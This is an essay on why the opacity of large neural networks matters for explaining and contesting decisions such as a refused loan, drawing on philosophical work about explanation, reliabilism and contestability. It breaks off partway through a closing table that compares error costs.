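# Why the opacity of large neural networks matters for explaining and contesting their decisions

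## How a network reaches a decision, and what explaining or contesting it means

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of small arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps come from training, an automatic procedure in which the program works through examples. The largest networks hold billions or trillions of these numbers. These networks write text and computer code, and organisations also use machine-learning systems to make decisions about people. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) lists health conditions, prison terms and job applications among the subjects of such decisions.

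Many researchers hold that no person can follow how a large network gets from a given input to a given output, a condition usually called opacity. Opacity hardly matters for a film recommendation, but it matters more when a bank refuses a loan, because the decision subject (the person the decision is about) may want to know what led to the refusal and whether they can contest it. Businesses often accept an opaque system that performs well, while courts, public bodies and lenders may owe people reasons.

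### The loan case

The applicant earns €32,000 a year, has spent 2 years in the current job, owes €8,000 and has one career break on file, for parental leave. The bank uses a scorecard, a list of points that its staff drew up in advance, and lends to anyone who scores at least 50.

| Item | Rule | Applicant | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 2 points per €1,000 | €32,000 | +64 |
| Time in the job | 5 points per year | 2 years | +10 |
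| Debt | minus 3 points per €1,000 | €8,000 | −24 |
| Career break | minus 10 points | 1 | −10 |
| Total | 50 needed | | 40 |

The bank refuses the application. Anyone with the scorecard can redo the sum and see what would have changed the result. The score would have been exactly 50 with another €5,000 of income, two more years in the job, or no career break on file.

### From a scorecard to a network

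The scorecard has the same form as the smallest working part of a network, the unit or artificial neuron. In the notation of UW MLGEO's *Neural networks (beginning with the perceptron)* (2026), a set of course notes, a unit multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the products together with a further number b, the bias, and passes the sum through a function f:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, output = f(z)

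For the loan card, the weights are 2, 5, −3 and −10, the bias is −50, and f gives "lend" when z is zero or more. The applicant's z is 64 + 10 − 24 − 10 − 50 = −10, which is below the cut-off. Replacing the hard cut-off with a smooth curve that turns z into a probability makes the card a logistic regression, a standard statistical tool. The blogger kripken (2026), who has a background in neuroscience and computer science, also links a single neuron to a logistic regression.

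Weights and biases are the network's parameters. A parameter is a number inside a network, set by training, that helps determine its output.

A network arranges many units in layers, and the outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. Adding even one intermediate unit can make the effect of one input depend on another. On the card, a career break takes 10 points off every applicant's score. Suppose the bank drops that line and adds a unit that computes (3 × number of career breaks) − years in the job, then passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The final sum subtracts 10 times the unit's output. For the applicant, the unit gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the break still takes off 10 points and the score is still 40. For the same break, a person with three years in the job loses no points, and a person with one year loses 20. With enough units in an intermediate layer, as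 kripken notes, a network can approximate any function from inputs to outputs as closely as one likes, which a single unit cannot do.

### Where the parameters come from

Someone at the bank chose the −10 on the card, but a training procedure sets the parameters of a network. To train a network for lending, the bank would collect the files of past borrowers and a record of who repaid, but it would not specify how to predict repayment from a file. The parameters start at more or less arbitrary values. The program runs one borrower's file through the network and compares the output with what happened. Suppose the network gives a 0.30 probability of repayment for someone who did repay. The training procedure works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that 0.30, and then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that raises it. It repeats this for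 a great many files.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained the same way, but on text instead of loan files. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), compares the first stage to the computer scientist Claude Shannon's game in which a player guesses a hidden passage word by word and hears the right answer after each miss. The model's guess is a set of probabilities for the next word, and each correction adjusts the parameters to make the right word more likely. Later stages adjust them further, using first examples of instructions with good responses, then pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one, and then problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Llama 3.1 405B, one model the textbook mentions, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces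 of words.

After training, the model produces text one token at a time. The program splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each with a list of numbers. The network's layers turn these lists into a probability for every possible next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the words "So long and thanks for" lead to probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the network again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

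If a bank gave a language model a loan file and asked for a decision, the model would produce the word "refuse" in this way. If the program draws tokens at random, a second run on the same file could produce a different decision. Many current models also write intermediate steps before the answer (written reasoning, or chain of thought), and those steps are also made of tokens.

Critics describe language models as statistical pattern generators. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, complained that systems like GPT-3, an early large language model, mimic statistical patterns and explain next to nothing about the world. The description is fair to the training and the output, since the model learns probabilities from data and generates text from them. It becomes a problem when someone says that models are only pattern generators. *against llm reductionism* accepts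 that comparisons with autocomplete are partly true, but objects that they bring in further claims without argument, such as that the models can only memorise, when there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms. Either way, the refused applicant learns from the description what kind of process produced the refusal, but not which patterns counted against them.

### Three sources of opacity

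In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people fail to understand automated decisions. The first is secrecy, as when a bank hides its scorecard to protect its business or to stop applicants from gaming it. The second is the reader's lack of training, since published code doesn't help someone who cannot read code. The third is the scale and complexity of the computation, which even a specialist who can see every parameter may be unable to follow.

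Disclosure removes secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for a person's lack of technical training, but neither does much about opacity that comes from a network's scale. Some companies release "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone may download in full. If a bank used one and published an applicant's file with permission, nothing about the computation would be secret, but the bank's own engineers might still be unable to tell the applicant why the bank said no. The debate over large networks is about this opacity from scale.

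*Deep opacity in AI*, by the philosopher Müller (2025), offers a newer division based on who lacks knowledge of the system. Opacity is "shallow" if the decision subjects do not know what the system does but the institution could find out, "standard" if the institution's analysts do not know either, and "deep" if the analysts could not possibly know what the system might do. A secret scorecard is a shallow case. The opacity of a large network is usually at least standard, and whether it is deep depends on how much researchers can learn by studying the network.

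In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the idea that networks are mysterious. They argue that people designed and built these systems, and so know their structure, their purpose and the function they are supposed to approximate. They also argue that unpredictable behaviour does not make networks mysterious, because every computational system, even a pendulum, sometimes behaves in ways nobody predicted.

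kripken answers with a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew between three levels of description: what a system is meant to achieve, the method by which it achieves it, and the physical or mathematical details underneath. Take a chess program. Its opponent may know that it aims to win and may have its binary code to hand, and still not know that it looks only three moves ahead, which is the fact that would help to beat it. Networks are in a similar position, well understood at the top and the bottom and poorly understood in the middle.

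In the loan example, the bank knows that the network is meant to predict repayment and that its arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition. It may not know whether the network treats a gap in employment as a sign of unsteady income. Peters concedes that any AI system remains, formally, a "mathematical glass box". kripken thinks much of the disagreement is over the word "understanding", and that seems right. But an applicant who wants to dispute a refusal needs to know about the middle level, such as how the network treats a gap in employment, and not just its purpose and arithmetic.

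### Explaining, justifying, changing and contesting a decision

An explanation is an account of what produced a decision. For the scorecard, the table of points is a complete one.

A justification explains why a decision is right by the standards that apply to it. The table contains no justification for deducting 10 points for a career break, or for counting parental leave as a career break. Müller gives the example of a rejected credit card application, where a person who asks "why?" wants reasons that would support the decision, and a list of causes isn't enough.

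The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" more broadly, for everything that bears on whether an institution can defend using a model, including its reliability and fairness across everyone it will be used to assess. Experts have to produce this evidence, and the public can expect an assurance that it exists. They note that another philosopher, Dishaw, disagrees and holds that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. Evidence that supports using a model may not supply those reasons. For example, a bank might prove that its model predicts repayment very well over a hundred thousand customers without showing whether it was right to refuse a particular one.

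Recourse is what a person can change to get a better decision next time. It assumes that the original decision was sound. In an example from Huang and Grote, a rejected job applicant can act on learning that one more internship would have led to an interview, but not on learning that being three years younger would have. On the loan card, the applicant could pay off €4,000 of debt, which would add 12 points and bring the score to 52. Earning €5,000 more would work just as well if the applicant stayed with the same employer. If the raise came from moving to a new employer, the years in the job would fall to zero, which would take away 10 points and return the score to 40.

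Contesting a decision means demanding, on stated grounds, that someone review or revoke it after it has been made. Huang and Grote consider a decision contestable when the person it concerns receives enough information to ground such a demand. They count correcting the decision or rerunning the procedure among the possible remedies. Contestation is adversarial. The applicant suspects an error and has to find it, while the institution may prefer that nobody does.

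A person can sometimes contest a decision without knowing how the model works. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her recorded debt is too high for her income. The record may be out of date, or a clerk may have mistyped it. She can find the error by checking the file against her own papers, and understanding the algorithm would not help her find it faster.

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how good the evidence must be. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They base their definition on the triggering standard, which is easier for a layperson to meet.

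The career break in the loan case is useless for recourse, since nobody can undo a leave already taken, but it is the most promising line on the card for contestation. The applicant can show that the 10-point deduction alone made the difference between 40 and 50, and that the break was parental leave. That ought to trigger a review. To overturn the refusal, the applicant would also have to establish that, under the law or the bank's own rules, the bank should not count parental leave against a borrower. The card does not include that information.

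### The same applicant, refused by a network

Now suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a network with billions of parameters, runs the same file through it, and again gets a refusal. Assume too, as Huang and Grote do for simplicity, that no employee makes the final decision. If one did, the applicant would also need to know how that employee interpreted the output.

The bank can still state which facts went into the network and let the applicant check them. It can report how well the network has predicted repayment in the past. Without looking inside the network, it can also delete the career break from the file and run the network again. If the answer changes to "lend", the applicant has a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which change to the input would have changed the decision. Together with the fact that the break was parental leave, this may well be enough to trigger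 a review. If the answer does not change, the break may still have affected the decision, because the network might detect it from a gap between two employment dates elsewhere in the file.

Nothing in the network corresponds to the line on the card that read "career break, minus 10 points". The bank's engineers could print every multiplication that led to the refusal, and the printout would be an accurate record of the causes, but no reviewer could compare it with a rule about parental leave. If the network is a language model, the bank can ask it for reasons and will get some, perhaps a fluent sentence about the applicant's short time in their current job. The same token-by-token process produces both that sentence and the verdict, and nothing in the process guarantees that the sentence is faithful, meaning that it gives the real cause of the decision. The applicant can still dispute the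 facts in the file, and may be able to show that the leave made the difference, but they cannot dispute the step from the leave to the refusal because nobody has been able to state it.

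## The argument that large networks cannot be explained to a person

Nobody at the bank can state the step from the parental leave to the refusal. According to one argument nobody ever will, at least not in a form the applicant could use. A computer scientist at Berkeley, Lee (2022), in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, supplied most of its parts. Put as strongly as possible, it runs like this:

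1. An explanation of a decision is a sequence of logical steps that leads to it.
2. People can follow only short sequences.
3. No short sequence of steps describes how a large network reaches a decision.
4. So a true account of the decision is too long for a person to use, and an account short enough to use is not true.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and it concerns only the opacity that comes from scale.

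The opening definition is demanding because it requires an explanation to list the logical steps behind a decision. That works for the scorecard, where the steps are a few multiplications, a sum and a comparison with 50. But saying that a manager turned down a candidate out of spite explains the decision without listing any logical steps. Anyone who counts a cause like that as an explanation can reject the definition, and with it the argument.

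### How many steps a person can follow

The claim about people goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, whose *Rationality, bounded* (2008) defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. Simon argued that people and firms often cannot calculate which choice would maximise their expected utility, although economists had assumed that they make that choice. In chess, one of Simon's examples, a player can see the whole board but is uncertain about the best move because no player can work through all the continuations. By Lee's rough estimate, people struggle with a few dozen steps, while computers take billions without difficulty.

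Simon's theory is about people who make decisions, and the argument extends it to people who read an account of a decision. The extension is reasonable, though checking a step is often easier than finding it. Readers can also use paper, share the work among a team, or have a computer check proofs that are too long for them. Even so, a full account of a large network would be far longer than a person could follow.

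*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* gives a range of ten billion to a trillion parameters for large language models. Someone who read one parameter per second, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion. Following the calculation would take longer, because a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token.

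| System | Parameters | Time to read them, one per second | Time to do the sums once, one operation per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan scorecard | 5 | 5 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Small language model | 10 billion | 317 years | 634 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 12,800 years | 25,700 years |
| Trillion-parameter dense model | 1 trillion | 31,700 years | 63,400 years |

For a language model, the last column gives the time for a single token. A 200-token refusal letter from the largest model in the table would take about 12.7 million years, not counting the time to process the loan file. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the time, but it would still be far longer than a human lifetime.

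These figures show that nobody can follow the network's whole calculation, but they leave open whether a short explanation exists. If the bank ran its scorecard on a laptop, a full record of what the transistors did would also be far too long to read, but the scorecard would still be a complete explanation.

### Why the arithmetic would not explain the decision anyway

Lee argues that even if someone could read the whole record, it would not explain the decision, just as the interactions of protons and electrons are a poor description of the outbreak of a war. Lee's main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its code has computers play millions of games against each other and refine a body of data from the results, but it contains no reason for playing one move over another. The same program with slightly different training would make different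 decisions, so whatever explains a particular decision must be in the trained numbers, which do not map simply onto things like "career break".

In *Opacity thought through*, the philosopher Beisbart (2021) makes a similar point by imagining a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a computer simulation. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she may not know that the first fact was the reason for the second, or what would have happened if the first had been different. To answer a loan applicant who asks "would you have lent to me without the career break?", someone in Susan's position would have to do a new calculation.

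This part of the argument seems right, and it applies well beyond neural networks. The physicist Steven Weinberg made the same point about a glass of water: a computer that followed every molecule would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the temperature or the turbulence in it. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the passage to show how hard it is to get from the details of a computation to what a scientist wants to know. But water does have a temperature, and a physicist who knows it can say a good deal about the water without the tape.

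### Opaque to whom, and by when

Humphreys also gave philosophers their standard definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given moment if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

Under this definition, something is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. The bank's scorecard is opaque to the applicant on the day of the refusal, and stops being opaque when the bank sends a copy. A network's full calculation is essentially opaque to any human being, for the reasons in the table.

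*On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) adapts the idea to language models and makes its time limit practical. The responsible person must be able to survey the steps soon enough for it to matter. Suppose a team of engineers could trace one loan refusal in six months, but the applicant had only thirty days to appeal. The refusal would not be essentially opaque, but the trace would come too late for the appeal. When a reader objected that hardly anyone knows how their own refrigerator works, Schliesser replied that this opacity is relative to the responsible agent. In the loan example, the bank's knowledge matters first, because the bank can tell the applicant only what someone there has found out.

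Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from human limitations. If so, the argument that large networks cannot be explained to a person relies too heavily on Simon, because a reader with a much better mind might still not understand them.

The weak point in the definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart points out that a computation can be divided into a few large pieces or a vast number of small ones. If the pieces are large, a person may well know them all, and the process is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The applicant has no use for any particular multiplication. They need to know whether the leave counted against them, by how much, and whether it would have counted against other people.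 Nothing in the table shows that a person could not learn these facts.

### Short accounts that are accurate enough

In this argument, an account is either true or not true, which is a stricter standard than most sciences use. For example, temperature leaves out almost everything about the molecules in a glass of water, but it is still an excellent guide to whether the water will freeze.

Climate simulations are a closer comparison, because they too run on computers and nobody can follow their calculations. Beisbart discusses a British climate model that predicted an average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know why the model gave that figure by knowing the starting conditions, the equations for the atmosphere and the ocean, and that tests show the program solves those equations properly. Saying how the figure would change under different assumptions about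 clouds is much harder, and Beisbart counts that as part of understanding it. Scientists wrote the climate equations before the program ran, but nobody wrote equations for the lending network that describe how borrowers behave. If training has produced something like them in the network, researchers have to discover it afterwards, which they have so far managed only in part.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves mathematically that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from the model on some inputs. This supports the claim that a usable account of a whole network is never exactly true. But the paper also shows that an explanation of the model's behaviour over a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than a global one and stay accurate within that range. The second result matters more to the refused applicant, who wants an account of one decision and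 perhaps of a few similar ones.

A small version of this is possible with the loan card. Take the modified card on which the points lost for a career break shrink with time in the job: the deduction is 10 × (3 × number of breaks − years in the job), or nothing if that is negative. For anyone with one break and less than three years in the job, a plainer rule gives exactly the same scores:

score = 2 × income + 15 × years in the job − 3 × debt − 30

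with income and debt in thousands of euros. The applicant gets 64 + 30 − 24 − 30 = 40, as before. For someone with one break and five years in the job, the rule is wrong by 20 points.

So a short account can be perfectly accurate near one case and wrong elsewhere. Even where it is accurate, it can hide the reason for a decision. The plainer rule omits career breaks because everyone in its range has had one, so the effect of the break is already included in the −30 and the 15 points per year. An applicant who received this rule could predict their score exactly but would never learn from it that they were refused the loan because of their parental leave.

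Ball makes a more pessimistic case in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay on AI policy that draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out its result is to carry out the work. Training searches for whatever works, whether or not anyone can understand it, and Wolfram expects it to find processes of this kind. Ball concludes that, if Wolfram is right, one could trace every step of a network and still have no general human-level explanation of why it works.

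Even if Wolfram is right, a system whose details are irreducible can still have a good summary at a higher level. There may be no shortcut to predicting where each water molecule will be in an hour, but the water's temperature is still informative. Lee offers a little evidence for the pessimistic view. When researchers evolved readable programs to play old Atari games, the programs played far worse than neural networks. That suggests short rules are hard to find for some tasks. It doesn't show that a given loan refusal lacks a short explanation, and lending decisions based on a few facts may be easier to capture in short rules than Atari play.

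The claim that no short account can describe a whole network exactly is therefore well supported. Whether a short account can approximately describe one decision is an open question, and the answer depends on the network and the decision.

### Statistics and reasoning

Some critics would say it is a mistake to look for the steps behind a language model's decision, because the model does not reason. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make this case in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, arguing that language models generate text from learned associations, and that the text looks like reasoning because people who were reasoning wrote much of the training data.

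Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thick oil, then says the battery is the likelier cause. A mechanic might give the same answer after comparing the causes, but on their account the model gives it because explanations of car trouble usually follow that pattern, including the final choice of a likelier cause. They also point to models that solve an arithmetic problem in one wording and fail in another, and to models that invent sources. They apply the same argument to models that write out intermediate steps, since those steps are also predicted tokens.

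If they are right, there is no reasoning to report at any length, which strengthens the claim that no short sequence describes the decision.

The best reply is that describing a system's workings as statistical calculation does not show that it lacks a particular mental capacity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this mistake the Redescription Fallacy. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is only neurons firing. The inference needs evidence for a further premise, that a system of this kind cannot carry out the process in question. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds that the goal of the first stage of training does not limit what the finished system can do. Later training changes the model's probabilities for the next token, and once a program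 lets the model use tools and feeds the results back, predicting that token becomes a way of choosing actions.

Experiments with a test called SCAN also show that training on examples can produce something that behaves like a general rule. In SCAN, a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and then has to handle combinations missing from its training data. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that many networks of the type behind today's language models have since reached good to perfect scores, some with changes to their design or extra training data. SCAN is a small artificial language, so these results don't show what a chatbot does with a loan file.

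Kempt and Lavie (2026) go further in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, where they define reasoning by what it achieves, as the ability to solve problems or produce new information. They conclude that a model that writes out steps, tests them and corrects them is reasoning. They concede that the process is brittle and lacks common sense, and that one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. They also cite a theoretical result that models of this type can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write intermediate steps than when they answer at once, so the steps can help solve the problem. Floridi and colleagues' statement that a language model "proves nothing" is out of date, as models now write proofs that a checking program accepts line by line.

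In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) leave open whether language models think at all. They argue that if the models do think, they probably do so only by association, and not rationally.

I think most readers would agree that the reply is right on one narrow point: learning from statistics does not show that a model cannot reason. What counts as reasoning is partly a matter of definition. But the dispute matters less to the applicant than it seems to. The scorecard does not reason, yet anyone can explain its decisions. A logistic regression learns its weights from the statistics of past loans, and a bank can print those weights on a page. A brilliant expert may reason well and still be impossible to follow. A network that reasons could leave the applicant no better able to understand a refusal than one that doesn't, unless the steps it writes down are the ones that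 produced the refusal.

### Judges are opaque too

Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The black box problem revisited* that the debate has focused on the wrong problem. They imagine an algorithm that recommends sentences for repeat offenders. Its designers know that it looks for patterns in past cases, but not which pattern led to a particular recommendation. The authors say that people know even less about how a human judge decides, because psychologists are still trying to work out how the mind finds patterns at all, and most decisions appear in the mind "as if from nowhere".

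People accept the judge anyway, which Brożek and colleagues attribute to the everyday habit of describing others in terms of beliefs and intentions. This habit makes human decisions look transparent. Algorithms do not fit it, so they seem strange, and Brożek and colleagues doubt that familiarity will change that. The surprising results algorithms produce also make people uneasy, even though the reason for using algorithms is to find what people would have missed.

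This challenges the definition at the start of the argument, at least as a standard for legal decisions, without disputing that people can follow only short sequences or that networks lack such sequences. Brożek and colleagues hold that the law requires a justification, which someone can construct after the decision. They sketch a two-part system. One part learns from past cases and proposes a decision, and the other searches the legal rules for an argument that supports it. If the second part finds no acceptable argument, the system rejects or revises the proposal.

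This would help in the loan case. The network would propose the refusal, and the second part would look for support in the original scorecard, with the career-break line removed because the law forbids counting parental leave. The applicant's score would then be 64 + 10 − 24 = 50, which is enough for the loan. The second part would find no argument for the refusal, so the system would reject it without anyone having looked inside the network.

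The comparison with judges is less convincing. It shows that people know more about how algorithms find patterns than about how minds do. But the applicant needs to know which pattern the network used, and Brożek and colleagues agree that nobody knows this. Their system does not identify the pattern either. If the applicant had €9,000 of debt instead of €8,000, the score without the career-break line would be 47. The system's second part would then find a good argument for the refusal, based on income, debt and time in the job. It would find the same argument even if the network had ignored the debt and refused because of the leave.

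## The argument that a tested track record is enough, and why businesses accept it

A bank could admit that nobody knows which pattern led to the refusal and still defend its network by pointing to tests showing that the network predicts repayment better than the scorecard did. On this view, good evidence that a system is usually right is enough to justify using it, even if nobody understands how it works. Doctors already use some medicines on this basis. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although the reason it helps is still uncertain.

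### How testing supports a model nobody understands

Developers usually test a network on held-out data, which are past cases that they keep away from the training procedure. They run the finished network on these cases and count the mistakes. What they want to know is the average loss over all the cases the network could meet in use, which Huang and Grote call the true risk. What they can measure is the average loss on the n held-out cases, the empirical risk:

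true risk = E[L(f(x), y)]

empirical risk = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is a case, f(x) is the network's output, y is what happened, and E is the average over all the cases the network could be given. L is the loss, or the penalty for a mistake. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates.

Suppose a lending network makes 800 mistakes on 10,000 held-out files. Its measured error rate is 8%, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7.5% to 8.5%. If it made 8 mistakes on only 100 files, the interval would run from about 4% to 15%. Neither calculation depends on how the network works internally. A tester would use the same method for a scorecard, a human clerk or a trillion-parameter network, so opacity makes no difference to this kind of evidence.

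The philosophers Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this into a theory of when people may believe a computer's results, which they call computational reliabilism. Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff cannot follow its calculations, but they are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma want more evidence of this reliability than one accuracy figure. Developers should compare the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results do not depend on some quirk of the model. They should also review its past successes and failures, and experts should judge its results.

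Durán and Jongsma also doubt that making the system transparent would help. Suppose a network classifies skin cancers, and a second program displays which features of a mole led to each answer. The doctor has an appealing picture, but still needs a reason to believe that it matches what the network did. If nobody can check the second program either, the doctor has the same problem with that program. This is a good objection to explanations from a separate program, but a much weaker one to a model that people can read directly, like the scorecard.

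Medical history is probably the best evidence for the track-record view, because many clear medical explanations turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers tried to protect people at high risk of lung cancer by giving them high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of those people developed cancer than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

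Several writers have concluded that insisting on interpretable systems even when they are less accurate could be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes the phrase but argues that clinicians may reasonably prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. Many clinicians do seem wary of opaque systems. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* describes opacity as a core obstacle to using them in high-stakes clinical decisions, but adds that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

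The comparison with medicines has a weakness, which is that most networks come with a different kind of track record from aspirin's. Aspirin has been tested in clinical trials, which compare what happens to patients under different treatments. Most networks are tested on held-out data, by comparing their predictions with past outcomes. Such a test can show that a network predicts well, but not that anyone is better off when an institution acts on the predictions.

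### What the test assumes

Results on held-out data carry over to new cases only if both come from the same probability distribution, with the same mix of people and the same relation between their records and their outcomes.

This can stop being true over time. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, describes a hypothetical system that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory in one postal district causes severe cancers, so the system learns to classify doubtful cases from that district as severe, which is justified at the time. Five years later the factory has closed, but the system still classifies those cases as severe, and some patients have operations they don't need. The hospital may never notice, because a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks like a success.

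Using a model can also change the cases it is applied to. In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average. They did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a test on held-out data would have confirmed the pattern. But if a hospital had used the network to decide who could go home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that made the prediction true. A defender of the track-record view can answer that the network was tested only on predicting deaths under normal care and should not have been used for anything else. That is fair, but it requires the people in charge to know which task the test covered. In this case Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

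The problem is more serious for the refused loan applicant. The bank trained and tested its network on past borrowers, all of whom had scored at least 50 under the old rules. The applicant scored 40, so the 8% error rate is not evidence about people like the applicant, however many past borrowers were in the test. The bank could address this without understanding the network. To get the missing evidence, it could lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and see who repays. It could also run a check that flags applicants who differ too much from past borrowers.

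An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 2% of applicants have taken parental leave, and the network is wrong for 30% of them but only 7.5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is still just under 8%. The bank would discover the problem only if it thought to test that group separately.

Finally, a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention systems that predicted patients' health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Someone who needs care but has received little of it has low costs. A model that predicts costs perfectly would therefore underrate that person's needs, and no test against cost data would reveal the mistake.

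### Believing a prediction and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma claim only that a reliable system can justify a doctor in believing a diagnosis. They say the doctor needs further reasons to act on it. In their example, a system predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once because waiting is risky, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and are trying to keep the baby safe.

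In lending, the network might reliably estimate a 20% risk that someone like the applicant will fail to repay. The bank decides whether to lend at that risk, and someone there can explain the decision without knowing anything about the network's parameters. The prediction and the decision are harder to separate when a system recommends an action directly. Véliz and colleagues point out that an opaque system that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain is worth an extra year of life, and that neither the patient nor the doctor can find that judgement in order to disagree with it.

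The philosopher Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, instead distinguishes between using a network's output as a conclusion and using it as a hint. In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so there was probably a connection to find. The mathematicians worked out what it might be and proved a theorem. In another example, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of these explained nearly all the variation in the predictions, which gave the researchers material for a better theory.

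Neither final result depended on trusting the network, because the theorem has a proof and geophysicists can test the revised theory directly. Duede supports the track-record view only in part, and is much more wary of outputs that serve as conclusions. Success on held-out data supports these outputs, but by the standards of most disciplines it does not usually justify them. When a high-stakes decision such as a diagnosis is based on an opaque output, being unable to say why the model gave that answer can raise reasonable doubt about the decision.

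### Why opacity costs many businesses little

Many commercial outputs are suggestions rather than conclusions. When a streaming service recommends a film, the viewer finds out within minutes whether the recommendation was good, and a bad one wastes only a little time. Viewers who dislike the recommendations can ignore them or cancel. The service can measure across millions of viewers whether a new version of its network leads people to watch more. Its income depends on viewers' overall response, so it has little reason to investigate any single recommendation.

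Online advertising works in much the same way. A company can show one version of its system to a random half of its customers and another to the rest, then compare sales a week later. This is a randomised trial, so these businesses can cheaply get the stronger kind of evidence that medicine has for its drugs.

A fraud alert is also a hint if the bank responds by asking the customer whether they made the payment. A false alarm takes a minute of the customer's time, and the bank learns from the reply whether the network was right. If the bank closes the account instead, the customer is seriously affected and may want reasons.

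A trading firm sees its profits and losses every day and can limit how much a model may lose. But profit is not all that matters, since a model that made money by manipulating prices would have an excellent record by the firm's own measure.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes a deliberate version of this attitude, in which people treat a model as a black box because its details don't matter for their purpose. The law firm Debevoise gives an example in its advice to businesses, *AI Explainability Explained* (2025). One of its lawyers spent 20 minutes with ChatGPT producing the article's cover art. Nobody can explain why the model used that font or those colours, but no explanation is needed. The firm contrasts this with a mortgage refusal, where the customer should learn the main factors behind the decision.

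This example uses invented figures to show how much the setting matters. An opaque model errs in 8% of cases, while a reasoned model, which gives checkable reasons for each decision, errs in 10%. A shop uses one of these models to make a million recommendations, and a public agency uses one to make 100,000 decisions about benefits.

| | Opaque model | Reasoned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in 1,000,000 recommendations | 80,000 | 100,000 |
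| Cost at €0.02 per error | €1,600 | €2,000 |
| Errors in 100,000 benefit decisions | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of errors that appeals correct | 10% | 60% |
| Errors left after appeals | 7,200 | 4,000 |

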